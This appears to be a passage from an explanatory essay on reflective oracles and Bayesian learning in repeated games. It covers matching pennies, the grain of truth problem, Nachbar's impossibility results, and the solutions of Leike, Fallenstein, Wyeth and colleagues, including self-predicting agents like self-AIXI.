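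A program may run forever without showing a light. Suppose one shows red on 30% of its runs, green on 20%, and runs forever on the rest. Under a more general version of the rules, the oracle must answer yes if *p* is below 0.3 and no if *p* is above 0.8. In between it may answer either way, as if it had divided the missing 50% between red and green. It answers even about a program that never shows a light, so its answers don't reveal which programs halt.

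### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle's rules have to hold for all programs at once, including programs that ask the oracle about each other. To see that this is possible, imagine an infinite table that lists a chance of red for every program and a chance of "yes" for every question. We can correct any such table by using the listed chances of "yes" to work out how the programs would behave, and the listed chances of red to work out how the oracle should answer. If this correction leaves a table unchanged, the table describes a reflective oracle.

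Suppose the table for the contrary Bob lists a chance of red of 0.8 and a chance of "yes" of 0.3. The correction changes the chance of red to 0.7, because Bob shows red whenever the answer is no, and the chance of "yes" to 1, because the oracle must say yes when the listed chance of red is 0.8. The correction leaves the table unchanged only if both entries are one half.

Brouwer's theorem, which guaranteed a correct election forecast, doesn't apply here because the oracle's answer jumps from no to yes as the chance of red passes *p*. Fallenstein and colleagues use a relative of it, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in which a correction may permit a range of results instead of just one. When the chance of red equals *p*, the rules permit any chance of "yes" from 0 to 1, which fills the gap. If the rules required a definite "no" there, the gap would remain and no oracle could answer correctly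 about the contrary Bob.

Because there are infinitely many programs, the proof needs a version of the theorem for infinitely many numbers. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't provide a way to find one.

### Matching pennies again

Alice and Bob can now play matching pennies by asking the oracle one question each. Alice wants to match Bob's coin, so she asks whether his chance of heads is above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob asks the same question about Alice and does the opposite. This avoids the endless regress because neither runs a copy of the other.

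If Bob's chance of heads were above one half, Alice would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails, which is a contradiction. A chance below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way, so his chance is exactly one half. Similar reasoning gives the same chance for Alice. All the randomness comes from the oracle, which draws each answer independently, so Alice learns nothing about Bob's answer from her own.

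Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Game theorists usually describe the players separately from the rest of the world, but here Alice asks the oracle about Bob just as she would ask about a program that simulates the weather.

Good predictions don't make these players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the oracle can tell each of them exactly what the other will do, but each still gets an extra point by defecting, so both defect. FairBot could cooperate with its copies because its rule doesn't depend on whether defecting would earn more points.

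### The grain of truth problem

So far each player has been able to ask about the other's actual program, but people usually have to learn how an opponent plays by watching. Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game every day. Alice starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy Bob might be following, and updates it after each day's moves. Game theorists say that her prior contains a grain of truth if it gives Bob's actual strategy a probability above zero, however small. Otherwise, no evidence can raise that probability above zero.

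Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, updating those beliefs leads in the long run to accurate predictions of play. Players who know their own payoffs and always choose the best reply to their beliefs then come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

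A small grain is enough for the same reason that Solomonoff's mixture of predictors worked. If Alice gives Bob's strategy any weight, her total penalty for bad forecasts is at most a fixed amount more than that of someone who knew his strategy all along, so she can't keep making much worse forecasts than that person.

It is hard to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set, but small examples exist. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose Alice and Bob each consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until day *t*, or until the other player defects, and defect forever after that", where *t* may be infinite. A player with these beliefs cooperates until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, then defects first and never stops. This strategy is also in the set, so the priors contain a grain of truth.

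Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the set of strategies no longer contains the best reply if we add tit for tat, which cooperates on the first day and then copies the opponent's last move. For example, a player who may be facing tit for tat can have a reason to cooperate again after a defection, but none of the original strategies does that.

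### Why natural priors fail

The same thing happens with many priors that seem reasonable. *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (Zambrano, 2004) retells an example from the economist John Nachbar. Each player believes that the other chooses every move at random with fixed odds, and estimates those odds from the moves so far. Each is therefore certain that the other ignores past moves, but both are wrong, because both use these estimates to choose their own moves. If the players also consider strategies that respond to past moves, their best replies become more complicated too, and may again fall outside the set of strategies they consider.

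Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense and they play best replies to those beliefs, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result.

Matching pennies illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose Alice's best strategy involves no randomness, and Bob considers that strategy possible. If the players consider similar strategies and don't rule out simple variations on them, Alice must consider it possible that Bob will follow her own strategy with heads and tails swapped. If he does, their coins never match. But if she learned to predict him, she would match his coin and win. So she can never learn to predict this strategy, even though she considers it possible. This is the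 contrary Bob again, and he appears here because Alice is open-minded about her opponents.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Alice only needs to be able to learn to predict opponents who play optimally, not every strategy she considers possible. Norman shows that this weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games, including games where the players want to coordinate. The swapped strategy is harder to dismiss in matching pennies, where Bob wins by choosing the opposite side of the coin from Alice.

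### A large class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle. Their players consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow, which includes every strategy an ordinary program can follow and many more. Leike and colleagues show that this class of strategies contains the best replies to its own members.

First, a program with the oracle must be able to combine all these strategies into one forecast of Bob. Solomonoff's method had difficulty here because some programs may never answer. The reflective oracle avoids this by dividing up their missing probability, so every program counts as a strategy.

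Second, a program with the oracle must be able to choose the best reply to that forecast. It could estimate the value of each move to any precision, but if two moves were exactly equal in value, it might never find this out by estimating. So it asks the oracle which move is better, as Alice did in matching pennies. If the moves tie, the oracle may answer at random, and either move is a best reply. The best reply is therefore in the class, and each player's prior gives some weight to the other's strategy even though both reason in the same way.

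Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the class fails one of the theorem's conditions. For every random strategy in the class, the class must also contain a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the random one would make with at least a certain probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that this fails with a diagonal argument. It numbers all the programs and describes a strategy that on day *t* asks the oracle what program *t* would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program in the class has a number, so on some day it makes a move that this strategy would never make.

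Wyeth and colleagues also answer an impossibility result from 2001. That result changes each payoff in matching pennies by a small random amount, so the two moves almost never have exactly the same value to a player. Rational players then have no ties to break at random, and each could exploit the other by predicting correctly. But the random amounts can be any real numbers, and most real numbers can't be produced by any program. The players' forecasts also include many programs that may never answer, and the oracle can make the two moves exactly equal in value by choosing how to divide up the missing probability.

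### Known and unknown games

The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know what game they are in. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know their payoffs and see each other's moves. Their later paper gives one. Players who start with a suitable prior over the whole class, and always play best replies, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds eventually show heads about half the time.

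Players who don't know the game can get stuck in poor strategies, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Bob always shows heads. Alice wins two thirds of the rounds, though she could win them all by always showing heads. Bob could also win every round by showing the opposite of her pattern. But each started out nearly certain that any departure from their own routine would mean never winning again. Both correctly predict what happens, and they win often enough that the risk of changing never seems worth taking.

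The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling. Alice picks one hypothesis about her surroundings at random, with probabilities equal to her current credences, and acts for a while as if she were certain of it. Then she updates her credences and picks again. This sometimes makes her try actions that a cautious player would avoid, and she learns enough from them to correct her prior.

If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best reply approaches 100%. This holds for any game that a program can run, as long as the numbers of players, moves and possible observations are finite. The game can be cooperative or competitive, and it can be a single endless game instead of the same game repeated. The players don't have to know at the start that other players exist. But they may still reply badly in situations that never arise, because they have had no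 chance to learn about them. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for games with several players.

### Answers in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any question. Bob could then run it on the question "Is the probability that I show red greater than one half?" instead of asking the oracle. The calculation involves no randomness, so Bob either always shows red or never does, and the oracle's probability of answering yes must be 1 or 0. An estimate to within one third is enough to tell Bob which. He can then show the other light, which contradicts the oracle. Asking the oracle avoids this contradiction because Bob gets only one random answer, not the probability of that answer.

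Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that get closer and closer to the right answer, though we may never know how close they are. For example, the halting problem is limit-computable. We guess "never halts" while a program is running and change our guess to "halts" if it stops. Our guess is eventually right, but as long as the program is running we can't tell whether it is right yet.

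A search program can find a reflective oracle by revising its guesses in stages. At stage *k*, it guesses the chance that the oracle answers "yes" to each of the first *k* questions, rounded to *k* binary digits. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether the results so far break the oracle's rules. If they do, it tries another guess, and if no guess at that stage works, it goes back and changes an earlier one. Each stage has finitely many possible guesses and a reflective oracle exists, so the search eventually settles on a guess for every stage.

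Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that practical methods could follow from their result. They may be right when the opponent can't repeat the calculation. But the guarantee holds only for the finished oracle, which nobody ever has, and Alice has to play her coin before the search is done. If she stops early and uses her current guesses, she is again a program with a time limit, and a Bob with slightly more time can defeat her.

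Demski and Garrabrant raise the related objection that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs. The theory therefore describes what such players could consistently believe about each other, but has little to do with how a person or computer with limited time should reason.

### Predicting one's own choices

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that predicts itself. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every environment a program could produce and plans its future moves in all of them. Self-AIXI, a variant proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own later moves as if they were someone else's, and chooses the current move that would work best if those predictions were right. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people do something similar, since we make plans without being certain we will follow them.

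The earlier work assumed that the agent's actual behaviour was among the possibilities the agent considered, but didn't describe any set of strategies for which this was true. The class based on a reflective oracle meets this condition, because a program with the oracle can make the agent's forecasts and choose its best move. An agent of this kind can give a probability to each of its later moves and still be free to choose them, whereas Alice couldn't always predict her own next answer correctly. The earlier proof of convergence also needed a condition on how sensibly the agent would act in situations it never reaches, which Wyeth and colleagues leave open.

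### Sharing an oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and the players must all use the same one. For example, the two drivers who meet on a narrow road want to keep to the same side. Under one reflective oracle, both always keep left. Under another, both always keep right. Under a third, each picks a side at random, and they end up on opposite sides half the time. But if Alice uses the first oracle and Bob uses the second, each wrongly expects the other to choose the same side, so Alice keeps left and Bob keeps right.

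Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. This assumption seems a more serious problem than the lack of a computable oracle, because it affects what the theory explains as well as whether anyone could use it. Drivers have trouble predicting each other when they have no convention about which side to keep to, and a shared oracle gives them that convention before they start. The objection is weaker if only Alice has an oracle. Her class of strategies includes everything an ordinary program can do, so she can still learn to predict a Bob who has never consulted an oracle.

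Another objection is that the players predict only probabilities. In matching pennies, Alice can correctly forecast a one-half chance that Bob shows heads and still lose half her games. Her predictions must stay this uncertain, so the oracle's random answers have to be private. If she could see the oracle's answer to Bob before she moved, she would know which side he was about to show and could match it. Similarly, the forecaster had to hide the last digit of her forecast from Bob until he had acted.

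This loss is limited. The oracle has to answer at random only where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, which in a game means that a player is exactly indifferent between moves. If Bob strictly prefers one move, as he does in the prisoner's dilemma, Alice can predict the move itself.
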